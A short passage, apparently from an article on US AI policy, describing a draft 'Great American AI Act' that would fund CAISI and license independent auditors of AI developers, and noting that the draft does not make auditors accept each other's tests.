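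The main proposals in Congress deal with auditors instead of tests. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and have it develop voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Transformer reports that the draft would also have CAISI license independent organisations to audit developers. A developer would have to hire one of them but could ignore its recommendations. Licensed auditors might eventually settle on common tests, but the draft's reported terms would not require one auditor to accept a test that another had approved. Qualification was meant to solve that problem for drug reviewers.
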